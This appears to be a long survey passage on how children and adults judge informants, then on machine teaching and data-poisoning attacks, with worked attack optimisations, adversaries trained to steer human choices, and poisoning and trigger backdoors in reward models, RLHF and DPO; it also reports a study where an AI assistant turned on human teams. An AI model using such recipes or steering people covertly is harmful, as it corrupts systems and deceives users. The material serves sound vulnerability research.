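In *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust*, Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger (2022) removed accuracy as a cue. They told four- and five-year-olds that one of two puppets had peeked under three cups. When asked about a cup, one puppet named the animal underneath before lifting the cup, while the other lifted the cup first. Both puppets performed the same actions and were always right, but only the first showed that he already knew the answer.

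| Question | Children | Chose the puppet who answered first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who peeked? | 64 | 69% | 58–80% |
| Who knows what is under the last cup? | 64 | 75% | 66–86% |
| Who knows, after the experimenter secretly swaps the animal? | 64 | 63% | 52–75% |
| Whom would you tell about the swapped animal? | 64 | 42% | 30–55% |
| The puppets disagree about the last cup. What is in it? | 32 | 75% | 59–91% |

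The last row matters most for trust, because nobody had prompted these children to think about who knew what. They could not have worked out whom to believe by counting correct answers. The results in the first two rows also held up when Aboody and colleagues repeated the experiment, and each row combines an original group of 32 with a second group of 32.

The effects are modest, though. If some children understood and the rest guessed, a score of 75% would mean that only half understood, and a score of 69% would mean that three in eight did.

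The researchers expected an even split in the third row because neither puppet had seen the swap, but children still credited the first puppet with knowing. They may have overestimated how far his knowledge extended, or they may have picked him because the question offered no better answer. They took about two seconds longer to answer than when asked who had peeked, which suggests doubt. In the fourth row, children had no clear preference about whom to tell, which fits the view that they knew both puppets were ignorant. But Aboody and colleagues point out that some children might have avoided the first puppet because peeking is naughty, while others might have wanted to correct him. Their results don't settle whether preschoolers track the limits of what someone knows. A designer would need to account for those limits, because a person who knew the old shelf well may know nothing about its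 replacement.

Preschoolers can also judge a teacher who tells the truth but leaves things out. In *Didn't know, or didn't show?*, Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon asked 34 children, mostly four and five years old, to rate teachers who demonstrated a toy with four functions. The children gave lower ratings to teachers who showed less, but were more lenient if the teacher had shown everything she knew. They had first watched a teacher demonstrate all four functions and heard that this was excellent teaching, because earlier work had found that children of this age need such an example. The children therefore already knew what the other teachers had left out, unlike a learner who has only the teacher's demonstration.

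### Adults who know an adviser's motives

Adults can track changes in how helpful an adviser is. Timothy Behrens and colleagues in 2008, and Andreea Diaconescu and colleagues in 2014, had people play games with an adviser whose helpfulness varied over time. In both studies, participants behaved much like a Bayesian learner that keeps revising its estimate of the adviser, and does so faster when the adviser seems changeable. However, the participants found out after each choice whether the advice had been good.

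Often the listener has no such feedback and has to judge the advice from the adviser's motives. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, worked out how a rational listener would do this, and they tested a version of the model in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025). Their adviser values an action $a$ at

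$$R_{\text{joint}}(a)=\lambda R_L(a)+(1-\lambda)R_S(a),$$

where $R_L$ is what the listener would gain from the action, $R_S$ is what the adviser would gain, and $\lambda$ is the adviser's benevolence, from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for pure altruism. The adviser tends to recommend whatever has the higher joint value, and the listener reasons backwards from the recommendation to $R_L$.

Suppose a listener is choosing between two credit cards, one worth 1 to the listener and the other worth 0, and initially thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. The adviser expects the listener to follow the advice, and recommends each card with probability proportional to $e^{5R_{\text{joint}}}$. If the adviser is a stranger with $\lambda=0.3$ who earns nothing, he recommends a card with probability 0.82 when it is the better one and 0.18 when it is the worse one, so his advice is informative.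 If he earns a bonus of 1 for recommending a particular card, he recommends it with probability 0.99 when it is the better one and 0.88 when it is the worse one. The listener learns very little from this recommendation, because he was very likely to recommend that card either way.

| Adviser | No bonus | Large bonus | No bonus, interests linked | Large bonus, interests linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
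| Stranger | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Close friend | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The figures are the listener's belief that the recommended card is better. In the last two columns, good cards tend to carry large bonuses. Before hearing any advice, the listener therefore gives a card with a large bonus a 0.75 chance of being better, and a card with none a 0.25 chance. In these columns, a bonus makes the advice more credible.

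In the first experiment, 626 American adults read about a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a partner who earned $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 for recommending a card. Others read similar stories about estate agents or doctors. Participants rated how good the recommended option was. Bigger bonuses made people more sceptical, especially of selfish advisers. The model's predictions for the 16 combinations of adviser and bonus closely matched the average ratings, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.99.

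A much simpler rule, which subtracted the adviser's incentive from the adviser's benevolence, did just as well, accounting for 31.9% of the variation in ratings compared with the model's 31.7%. The second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished the model from the rule by linking the parties' interests, for example by splitting the referral bonus equally. People now trusted advice more when the bonus was larger. The model's correlation with average ratings was 0.96 in all three stories, while the simpler rule's ranged from −0.21 to −0.59. A rule that added the incentive instead of subtracting it would have fitted this experiment but not the first. Oktar and colleagues accept that people may switch between simple rules depending on the situation.

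The experimenters helped these participants a lot by telling them exactly what each adviser stood to gain. In the second experiment, they also explained why both sides would benefit, and excluded 83 people who had not understood this. The advisers were imaginary and nobody lost money. People can evidently make good use of a motive when someone discloses it to them, but a manipulative teacher won't disclose it.

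### Misleading people with the truth

Adults may do worse when the adviser says nothing false. Suppose ten patients took a drug, and an investigator can report that all, most or some of them improved, that most did not, or that none did. An investigator who wants to inform people picks the most specific true statement. He would say "most did not" if one to four patients improved, so a trusting listener who hears "some improved" concludes that exactly five did. An investigator working for the manufacturer picks the most flattering true statement. He would say "some improved" for any number from one to five, so a wary listener guesses the average, which is three. If he says it when two patients improved, the trusting listener's estimate is too high by three and the wary listener's by one. But if the investigator wanted to inform people and five improved, the trusting listener is right and the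 wary listener's estimate is too low by two.

Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, found the same trade-off in a fuller Bayesian model. Trusting listeners learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy to persuade. Wary listeners learned more slowly but reached more accurate conclusions even when the speaker wanted only to persuade, because they considered what else the speaker could have said.

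People seem to do less well than those simulated listeners. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on vigilance in language models, cites a 2026 study by Fang and colleagues as evidence that listeners fail to guard against speakers who exploit the way they infer unstated meaning. *Falsehoods offer no persuasive advantage over selective facts*, a randomised experiment from 2025, fits that finding. Participants read news articles that a language model had written from selected facts, exaggerations or inventions. Inventions had a large effect on readers' opinions, but no larger than the effect of selected facts, so a propagandist who expects fact-checkers loses little by using only true statements.

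People also seem more likely to believe false claims from someone who ignores the truth than from someone who is trying to deceive them, according to a study reported in *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* (Dolan, 2026). This difference is reasonable, because when a known liar claims something, that is evidence that it is false. But repetition also made the indifferent speaker's claims feel much truer, although it added no evidence.

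### Belief by default or vigilance by default

Psychologists disagree about what people do when they have no reason to doubt what they are told. Daniel Gilbert thinks they believe first and check later, if at all. Timothy Levine argues in his truth-default theory that people presume others are honest until something triggers suspicion, and that this usually serves them well because most people are honest most of the time. Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier reply that people always check to some degree, even if they rarely notice it.

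Researchers who argue that people are vigilant have trouble explaining the sticker game. They can say that young children mostly deal with adults who mean well, so checking would gain them little. That would explain why the children believed the first lie, but hardly why they believed the eighth. The effects of repetition and of selected facts are also hard for these researchers to explain. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) adds another difficult result. In its online experiments, which paid participants for accuracy, false numbers had little or no effect on beliefs, but false stories had a substantial one.

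Belief by default fits those results better, but it fits poorly with how people judge news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined data from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They were also better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, by 0.32 standard deviations. If people began by believing and sometimes failed to correct themselves, they should have been better at accepting true news than at rejecting false news.

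Levine's theory can explain skepticism in headline experiments, since asking people whether a headline is accurate already gives them a reason for suspicion. On Gilbert's theory, participants also had time to reconsider. Researchers who think people are vigilant can similarly explain gullibility by saying that the matter wasn't important enough to check. Both sides expect people to become wary when they learn that an adviser is earning a commission, so Oktar and colleagues' experiments can't decide between them. A decisive test would need a speaker with a hidden motive, listeners with something to lose, and a measure of belief that doesn't itself make them suspicious.

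Sperber's claim that speakers are honest because their hearers are vigilant might be right even if hearers aren't very good at detecting lies. Setionago (2026), in *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*, reports four large experiments in which true messages persuaded people more than false ones. But *Why Don’t People Lie More* found that senders often overestimate how much more believable their true messages are than their false ones. Some speakers may therefore be honest because they think lying is harder to get away with than it is.

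## Finding the most damaging training set

Nobody can write down exactly how a child or an adult learns. The designer of a machine learner can, and can therefore calculate the most damaging lesson that a teacher could give it. The calculation comes from machine teaching, which Zhu and colleagues write as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{D}\ \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat\theta)+\eta\,\text{TeachingCost}(D)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat\theta=\text{MachineLearning}(D).$$

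Here $D$ is the training set and $\hat\theta$ is the model the learner gets from it. The teaching risk measures how far that model is from the one the teacher wants. The teaching cost might be the number of examples, and $\eta$ sets the weight on that cost. The teacher can't set the model directly, so $\hat\theta$ has to be what the learner's training rule produces from $D$.

In one example, a learner has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, where the right answer is "no" below the cut-off and "yes" above it. To get within 0.001 of the cut-off, the learner needs about 1,000 random examples, or about 10 if it can choose which points to ask about. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

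A teacher with a wrong goal also needs only two examples. If the true cut-off is 0.3 and he wants the learner to believe it is 0.7, he can label 0.6995 "no" and 0.7005 "yes". Only the first label is false. A training-set attack is the same optimization problem as teaching, with a different target. The attacker usually starts from an existing training set and tries to keep his changes small, since large changes are easier to notice. The single load of 3 on the strong shelf was a small attack of this kind.

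A designer can use the program to measure how vulnerable a learner is, by choosing a harmful target and finding how little effort it takes to reach it. Zhu and colleagues give two variants. The designer can fix how close the learner must come to the target and look for the training set that takes the least effort, or limit the effort and look for the set that does the most harm. Repeating the second calculation with different limits gives a curve of damage against effort. Helpful teachers can use the same variants. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) addresses how to teach a reward learner what it needs to know with the fewest environments and pieces of feedback.

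### The attacker's problem and the learner's

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, worked out how to solve the attacker's problem for a broad family of learners. They write it on two levels:

$$\min_{D}\ R_A(\hat\theta)+E_A(D,D_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}O_L(D,\theta).$$

$D_0$ is the original data. $R_A$ is the attacker's risk, such as the distance between the learned model and his target, and $E_A$ is the effort of changing $D_0$ into $D$. $O_L$ is the learner's own objective, typically its error on the training data plus a penalty for large parameters. The attacker chooses $D$ at the upper level, and the learner fits a model to it at the lower level.

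This is hard because the attacker can't judge a change to the data without knowing what the learner would learn from it. Such two-level problems are NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for solving all of them. But if the learner's objective is smooth and convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point, the learner always ends where the slope is zero. Mei and Zhu therefore reduce the problem to one level by replacing the lower level with the equation $\partial O_L/\partial\theta=0$ or, if the learner has constraints, with a few more equations called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions.

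The equation also tells the attacker how the model will shift when he changes the data. Write $f(D,\theta)$ for its left-hand side. If the data move a little, the model has to move too, to keep $f$ at zero, so

$$\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial D}=-\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial D}.$$

The ridge regression learner whose teacher had to exaggerate to teach it the right slope sees one example with $x=1$ and chooses the slope $w$ that minimises $(y-w)^2+w^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $f(w,y)=2w-y=0$. Since $\partial f/\partial w=2$ and $\partial f/\partial y=-1$, the slope changes by half as much as $y$ does. An attacker who wants to move the slope from 1 to 2 has to raise $y$ from 2 to 4.

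He may decide to stop earlier. If he minimises $(w-2)^2+0.25\,(y-2)^2$, where the first term is his risk and the second is his effort, the best choice is $y=3$, which leaves the slope at 1.5.

With many examples and parameters, the attacker proceeds by small steps:

1. Train the learner on the current data.
2. Use the formula to find out how the model would respond to a change in each value.
3. Move all the values slightly in the direction that reduces risk plus effort, without leaving the range of changes he is able to make.
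4. Retrain the learner and repeat.

(The paper prints the third step with a plus sign in front of the gradient, which would increase the total. It should be a minus.)

### Wine, spam and lake ice

Mei and Zhu tried the method on three public data sets. The first listed 11 measurements and a quality score for each of 1,600 wines, and they reduced the score to good or bad. The learner was a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups. Their imaginary attacker wanted to make it look as if only alcohol was related to quality. This took an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler attack that moved every wine just far enough to fit the attacker's model.

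The second data set held 4,601 emails. The learner used logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an email is spam, and the attacker wanted it to ignore the word "credit". Erasing the word from every email achieved this at an effort of 390, while the optimised attack needed 232. The optimised attack made "credit" rarer in spam and more common in legitimate email until the word no longer helped to distinguish the two.

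The effort falls by 28% and 41%, but the effort values themselves are of little use to a defender. Each is a weighted sum of squared changes to the measurements, so it is useful mainly for ranking attacks on the same data. The attacker could also edit the measurements of every wine and every email, a contamination rate of 100%, and few real attackers have that much access.

The spam attack may also be possible with less effort than 232. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) points out that nobody had certified the earlier attack as globally optimal, and it recasts the problem with the aim of finding the best attack overall. A search by small steps can settle on an attack that no small change would improve, even though a very different attack would take less effort. The designer should therefore treat the result as an upper limit on the effort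 an attacker needs, since a learner that withstands the best attack its designer could find may still be vulnerable to a better one.

Mei and Zhu could find an exact answer for the third data set, the number of days each year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted by least squares sloped down by 0.1 days a year, a sign of warming. The attacker wanted to flatten the line by altering the day counts. Mei and Zhu found two ways to do this, which produced very different records.

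### Five points and several ways to flatten them

A regression small enough to do by hand shows where the difference comes from. Let $x$ run from −2 to 2 in whole steps, and let $y$ be 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. As the $x$ values average zero, the least-squares slope is

$$\frac{\sum x_iy_i}{\sum x_i^2}=\frac{-4-1+0-1-4}{10}=-1.$$

If the attacker adds $\delta_i$ to each $y_i$, the slope rises by $\sum x_i\delta_i/10$. To flatten the line, he needs $\sum x_i\delta_i=10$. A change at either end shifts the slope twice as far as the same change at $x=1$ or $x=-1$, and a change in the middle doesn't affect it.

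Suppose he minimises the sum of squared changes. Large changes then add disproportionately to the sum, so he spreads the changes across the points in proportion to $x$, with $\delta_i=x_i$. Every point lands on $y=0$. The middle point was already there, and the other four move by a total of 6.

If he minimises the sum of absolute changes instead, moving one point by 5 adds as much to the sum as moving five points by 1. He should then make changes only where each unit of change has the most effect. Raising the last point by 5, from −2 to 3, is enough, because $2\times5=10$.

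| What the attacker minimises | New values of y | Total change | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared change | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Absolute change | 2, 1, 0, −1, 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Absolute change, keeping every value between −2 and 2 | 1, 1, 0, −1, 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Largest single change | 0.33, −0.67, 0, 0.67, −0.33 | 6.67 | 1.67 |

The slope is zero in every row. In the third row, the attacker keeps every value within the original range and still needs a total of only 5. The two end points are equally useful to him, so he can divide the 5 between them however he likes.

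The lake records followed the same pattern. Penalizing squared change produced an attack that tilted the whole century of records about its middle, while penalizing absolute change produced one that altered only the final year. If the slope is exactly −0.1, the first attack moves no year by more than 5 days, while the second adds about 170 frozen days to that final year. An analyst would notice the second attack immediately but could easily miss the first.

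The attacker's cost function therefore determines what a defender will see. Mei and Zhu suggest using computed attacks to direct human analysts to the records most at risk, such as the extreme ones in a regression. This is good advice if the attacker wants to keep the total change small, but it fails if he wants to avoid outliers, because he will then choose an attack that leaves none. A designer who doesn't know what the attacker wants to avoid should compute the attack under several cost functions.

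Many teachers supply labels, which can't be changed by small amounts. For these, *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, also by Mei and Zhu (2015), assigns each possible flip a cost and a gain, which is how much better the new label fits the attacker's model. Finding the best set of flips within a budget is NP-hard, but a greedy attacker, who repeatedly picks the flip with the most gain per unit of cost, is guaranteed at least $1-1/\sqrt e$, or about 39%, of the greatest possible gain. On 699 breast tumour records, the greedy attack accumulated gain much faster than random flipping. However, a high gain only pushes the learner towards the attacker's model and doesn't guarantee that the learner will adopt it.

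### Learners that update step by step

A learner may also revise its model after each example, which lets the attacker watch the effect of one lesson before he chooses the next. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, treats this as a problem in control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system to a desired state at low cost. The learner is the system, its current model $w_t$ is the state, and each training example $u_t$ is an input. The learner's update rule gives the next state, $w_{t+1}=f(w_t,u_t)$, and the attacker minimises

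$$g_T(w_T)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}g_t(w_t,u_t).$$

The first term measures how far the final model falls short of the intended harm. The remaining terms add up the effort of preparing each example. Training on a whole data set at once is the special case with a single step.

Suppose a robot estimates a shelf's limit and moves its estimate halfway towards each new report. The true limit and the current estimate are both 10. A seller who wants the estimate to be 4 after three reports could say 3.1 each time. If we measure each lie by its distance from 10, the squares of these lies add up to 141. A seller who wants to keep that total as small as possible would instead report 7.7, then 5.4, then 0.9, which move the estimate to 8.9, 7.1 and 4 and bring the total down to 110. He saves the biggest lie for last because each new report halves the influence of the earlier ones.

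The seller could plan this because he knew what the honest reports would have been. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) consider an attacker who alters examples as they arrive, without knowing which ones will come next. The attacker estimates the distribution of future examples from those he has seen, plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again. In their experiments, these attacks were nearly optimal.

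They also prove a limit on what the attacker loses by working from an estimated distribution:

$$\frac{\gamma\,C_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of one step, $\gamma$ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before, and $\varepsilon$ is the error in the estimated distribution. When the list of possible examples is fixed, observing four times as many examples halves the guaranteed limit on the attacker's loss. The guarantee can be weak. With $C_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit is 9, but the attacker's total cost could never exceed 10 anyway. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the limit is a more useful 0.9.

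### Adversaries trained to steer people

People's update rules aren't known, but a researcher can fit one to their behaviour. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) collected the choices of people playing simple games and trained a small neural network to predict them. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network towards a chosen result, because training it on live volunteers would have taken far too many rounds. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

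| Game | What the adversary controlled | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two squares, some choices earning a reward | When each square would pay | 157 | 70% chose the target square, against 50% for an even split |
| Press a key for a common shape and not for a rare one | When the rare shape appeared | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with random timing |
| Invest money with a partner for ten rounds | How much the partner paid back | 209 | The adversary earned more than a partner who repaid at random |

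On average, 70% of each person's choices went to the target square. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply give the target more. It assigned the target's rewards when people were likely to choose the target. It assigned the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose that square, and they never saw them. Every reward people saw was real, so the adversary steered them by selecting which rewards they saw, much like choosing which true examples to show.

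The second result amounts to about two extra errors in 350 trials. The adversary in that game had no information about the person's performance and could only set the order of the shapes. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people's attention had begun to slip.

In the investment game, each person had 20 units a round to invest. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. The adversary began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. It learned this patient deceiver's strategy by trial and error against the model of human investors. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to make the two players' earnings equal. When it played with 155 other people, the gap in earnings was smaller than with either the random partner or the selfish adversary, so the same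 method can also be used for a benign goal.

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* describes a later competition that compared such models with ordinary psychological know-how. Teams used one or the other to design reward schedules that would bias people's choices as much as possible. Hebrew University's summary of the study, *Beyond intuition*, reports that well-calibrated models can steer behaviour with surprising accuracy.

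*Learning to Lie* reports a similar result in a setting closer to everyday use of AI. In this 2025 experiment, an AI assistant worked normally with 25 human teams for 10 rounds and then attacked them for 15. The teams' final scores were lower than projected from their first 10 rounds. The assistant did more damage when it planned its attack with a model learned from data than with one based on psychological theory. The size of the damage is uncertain because one kind of attack was tested on 12 teams and the other on 13, and the score without an attack is a projection.

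There has also been some progress on detection. *Attractor Inversion* (2026) replaces the neural network that stands in for people with one that has only four hidden units, which is small enough to analyse. It finds that adversarial rewards change the overall pattern that people's choices drift towards, rather than pushing them one choice at a time, and it proposes a way to audit reward schedules for covert steering. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) applies the two-square and investment games to language models.

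### When the attacker knows less

All of these calculations need a model of the learner. Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm completely, which they call a strong assumption and a starting point. They also assume that the learner keeps applying its usual rule to whatever data it receives. Zhu acknowledges that most work of this kind leaves out the learner's countermoves.

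Knowing the learner slightly wrongly can spoil an attack. In a case that Zhu and colleagues work through, a teacher wants a ridge regression learner to arrive at a slope of 1. He thinks the penalty weight is 1, so he shows $x=1$, $y=2$. The weight is really 2, and the learner arrives at

$$\frac{xy}{x^2+2}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

Secrecy about the algorithm gives the learner little protection, however, because the teacher can ask for predictions or choose extreme examples. If he asks for a prediction at $x=1$, he will get 2/3, work out that the weight is 2, and know that he should have shown $y=3$. If the answers are noisy, he just has to ask more often. He could also skip the question and show a more extreme example, where the weight matters less. With $x=10$ and $y=10$, the learned slope is 0.99 if the weight is 1 and 0.98 if it is 2.

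A mistake about the general type of learner weakens the attack more. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary against a standard learning algorithm and then tested it in simulation on their model of people. The model chose the target 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on people's choices, so the advantage over an even split fell from 26 percentage points to 8. Relying on any model of people also carries a related risk. The adversary pushes the model into situations that the original players never met, where its predictions may be poor. If a designer uses the model to measure exposure to such attacks, any errors in those predictions will carry over into the measurement.

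*Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) drops the assumption that the learner reasons without mistakes. The teacher looks for a set of examples that will probably lead the learner to an approximately correct conclusion, and the paper compares several versions of this idea with a few sessions of teaching language models. An attacker would also be limited to finding examples that probably lead the learner to approximately the conclusion the attacker wants.

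An attacker can do damage without knowing exactly where the learner will be used. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker changes the responses in real training data, within a limit, to increase a regression model's error on clean examples they know. The error also rose on test data they had not used.

The model's size is a greater obstacle. The formula for the gradient contains a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, so a network with a million parameters has a matrix with a trillion entries. The attacker has to invert this matrix, or find a way to avoid inverting it, at every step. A neural network's loss function also isn't convex, so a slope of zero doesn't guarantee that the learner has reached its best model. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) approximates the matrix with less computation,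 and one of its tests is poisoning a handwritten-digit classifier.

Even for a good attack on a large network, the average success rate can be a misleading measure of exposure. Researchers often calculate it by choosing a few test items at random and trying to make the trained model misclassify each one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, object that some items are much easier to attack than others. They would judge an attack by the items that are hardest to poison. A defender needs to find the easiest ones, because an attacker who can choose a target will start with those. Xu and colleagues show that how a model learns from clean data gives a rough indication of which items these are.

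## Testing reward learners with corrupted demonstrations and preferences

A reward learner acts on what it infers from people's feedback, so a false inference can lead directly to harmful behaviour. Most reward learners are too large for anyone to calculate the most damaging training set exactly, so researchers corrupt part of the data, train the learner on it, and measure how its behaviour changes. In some experiments an attacker fully achieves his goal by changing 0.3% of the labels, while in others he achieves little more than half of it by changing 10%. Much of the difference depends on how many honest examples cover the case he is targeting.

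### How comparisons become rewards

Many reward learners ask people to compare two options, such as two answers to the same question. The usual way to turn these choices into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}},$$

where $R$ is the reward. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. If the gap is 0, people choose A half the time, and if it is 1, they choose A 73% of the time.

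The learner looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. With a single pair of options, the best estimate makes the predicted share of votes for A equal to the actual share, which gives

$$R(A)-R(B)=\ln\frac{\text{votes for A}}{\text{votes for B}}.$$

Suppose 70 of 100 comparisons favour A over B. The estimated reward gap is $\ln(70/30)=0.85$. If a misleading annotator changes 20 votes from A to B, the options tie. Changing 21 votes leaves A with 49 and B with 51, a gap of −0.04. That gap is tiny, but a learner that always picks the option with the higher estimated reward will now pick B.

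If a comparison appears only five times and splits 4 to 1, the estimated gap is 1.39. This preference seems stronger than the other one, but changing two labels reverses it.

In a data set of 10,000 comparisons, those two labels are 0.02%, while the 21 labels are 0.21%. Even if a designer could limit the contamination rate to 0.1%, an attacker could corrupt ten labels. That would be too few to reverse the case with 100 comparisons, but enough to reverse five cases with five comparisons each. A designer can therefore learn little about exposure from the contamination rate without also knowing how many comparisons cover each case.

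Random mistakes by honest annotators do much less damage. If 21 of the 100 annotators press the wrong button, about 15 of the mistakes will fall on votes for A and 6 on votes for B, so A still leads by about 62 to 38, with a gap of 0.47. The attacker does more harm with the same number of labels because he changes only votes for A. Thin coverage makes honest mistakes more dangerous too. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, mistakes will reverse the 4-to-1 case about one time in 20 and practically never reverse the 70-to-30 case.

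A real reward model is usually a neural network that scores answers by their features, so a label on one answer also affects the scores of similar answers. This can protect a case that few comparisons cover, because the model also uses evidence from similar cases. But it also lets an attacker influence a case without changing any of the comparisons that cover it.

### Changing recorded rewards

Researchers studied attacks on ordinary reinforcement learning before they turned to human preferences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner receives a numerical reward after each action and looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who edits the rewards in a stored batch of experience, changing them as little as possible, so that the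 learner adopts a policy the attacker has chosen. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), the attacker can also change how the environment responds to the learner's actions.

Coverage matters here too. Imagine a robot that has tried one way of stacking a shelf 100 times, with an average reward of 5, and another way five times, with an average of 3. To make the second way look better by 1, an attacker has to shift the difference between the averages by 3. If he minimises the sum of squared changes, he raises each of the five rewards for the second way by about 2.9 and lowers each of the 100 rewards for the first way by about 0.14. The squared changes add up to about 43. If the robot had tried both ways 100 times, the smallest possible total would be 450.

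This attacker needs access to stored numbers. An attacker who wants to corrupt human feedback may only need to get hired as an annotator.

### Bad demonstrations

Many versions of inverse reinforcement learning summarise each demonstration by its features, such as the share of steps that someone takes on grass, and look for a reward whose best behaviour has the same average features. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrations are bad, the average becomes

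$$\mu=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mu_{\text{good}}+\varepsilon\,\mu_{\text{bad}}=\mu_{\text{good}}+\varepsilon\,(\mu_{\text{bad}}-\mu_{\text{good}}).$$

The shift is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and to how much the bad demonstrations differ from the good ones. If good walkers take 2% of their steps on grass and bad walkers take 80%, the average rises to 5.9% when 5% of the walkers are bad. The learner will still conclude that people mostly avoid the grass.

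A small shift in the averages can still reverse a preference that few demonstrations cover. Suppose only four of 100 walks pass a flower bed, and all four walkers go round it. Someone then adds five walks that go straight through. Bad demonstrations now make up only 4.8% of the data, but five of the nine walkers who reached the flower bed trampled it, so the learner infers that people slightly prefer trampling it.

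Behavioural cloning is a simpler method that copies what the demonstrator did in each situation, without inferring a reward. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) tests it with clean-label attacks, in which every demonstrated action remains correct. Checking the actions alone would therefore not reveal the attack. The attacker adds a visual pattern to some of the observations in the demonstrations, so the robot learns a false association between the pattern and an action. The study varied the amount of poisoned data and the type and size of the pattern, and found the resulting policies highly vulnerable. Showing the pattern at moments chosen using a measure of the policy's uncertainty did more damage than showing it at random.

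The demonstrations are also only one part of a robot's training data. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) examines data poisoning in open-source robotics, where developers often train on data that strangers have shared. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) is about attacks on collision meshes, the simplified shapes that a program uses to work out when objects touch.

### Poisoned human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on comparisons. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty with weight $\beta$ discourages it from moving too far from the original model. If training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, the probability of giving an answer $y$ becomes

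$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model.

A small $\beta$ magnifies differences in reward. If $\beta=0.1$ and the original model gives A and B equally often, a 70-to-30 vote for A makes the trained model $(70/30)^{10}$, or about 4,800, times as likely to give A as B. In the 4-to-1 case, the trained model is a million times as likely to give A before the attack, but 58 times as likely to give B after an attacker changes two labels. Real training seldom produces ratios this extreme, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

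In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered an annotator who writes some of the prompts and labels the answers. The annotator wants to plant a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally unless the input contains a secret trigger. To do this, he includes the trigger in some harmful requests and labels the more harmful answer as the better one.

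In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) allowed the attacker to change only labels. The attacker wanted the model to give longer answers, which can cost users more because providers commonly charge by length. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) instead added new comparisons to public data sets. These comparisons favoured answers that mentioned a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, positively or negatively.

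*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that applies to any option a reward model can score. The attacker can flip a limited number of preference labels to promote a target option above others or demote it below them. Wu and colleagues mostly tested the hardest cases, in which the attacker tried to promote the option that a reward model trained on unaltered labels ranked last, or demote the one it ranked first.

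Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues tested DPO by flipping labels with and without a trigger in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024).

| Study | Attacker's aim | Share corrupted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model prefers harmful answers after a trigger | 0.5% | Accuracy after the trigger falls from 75% to 44% |
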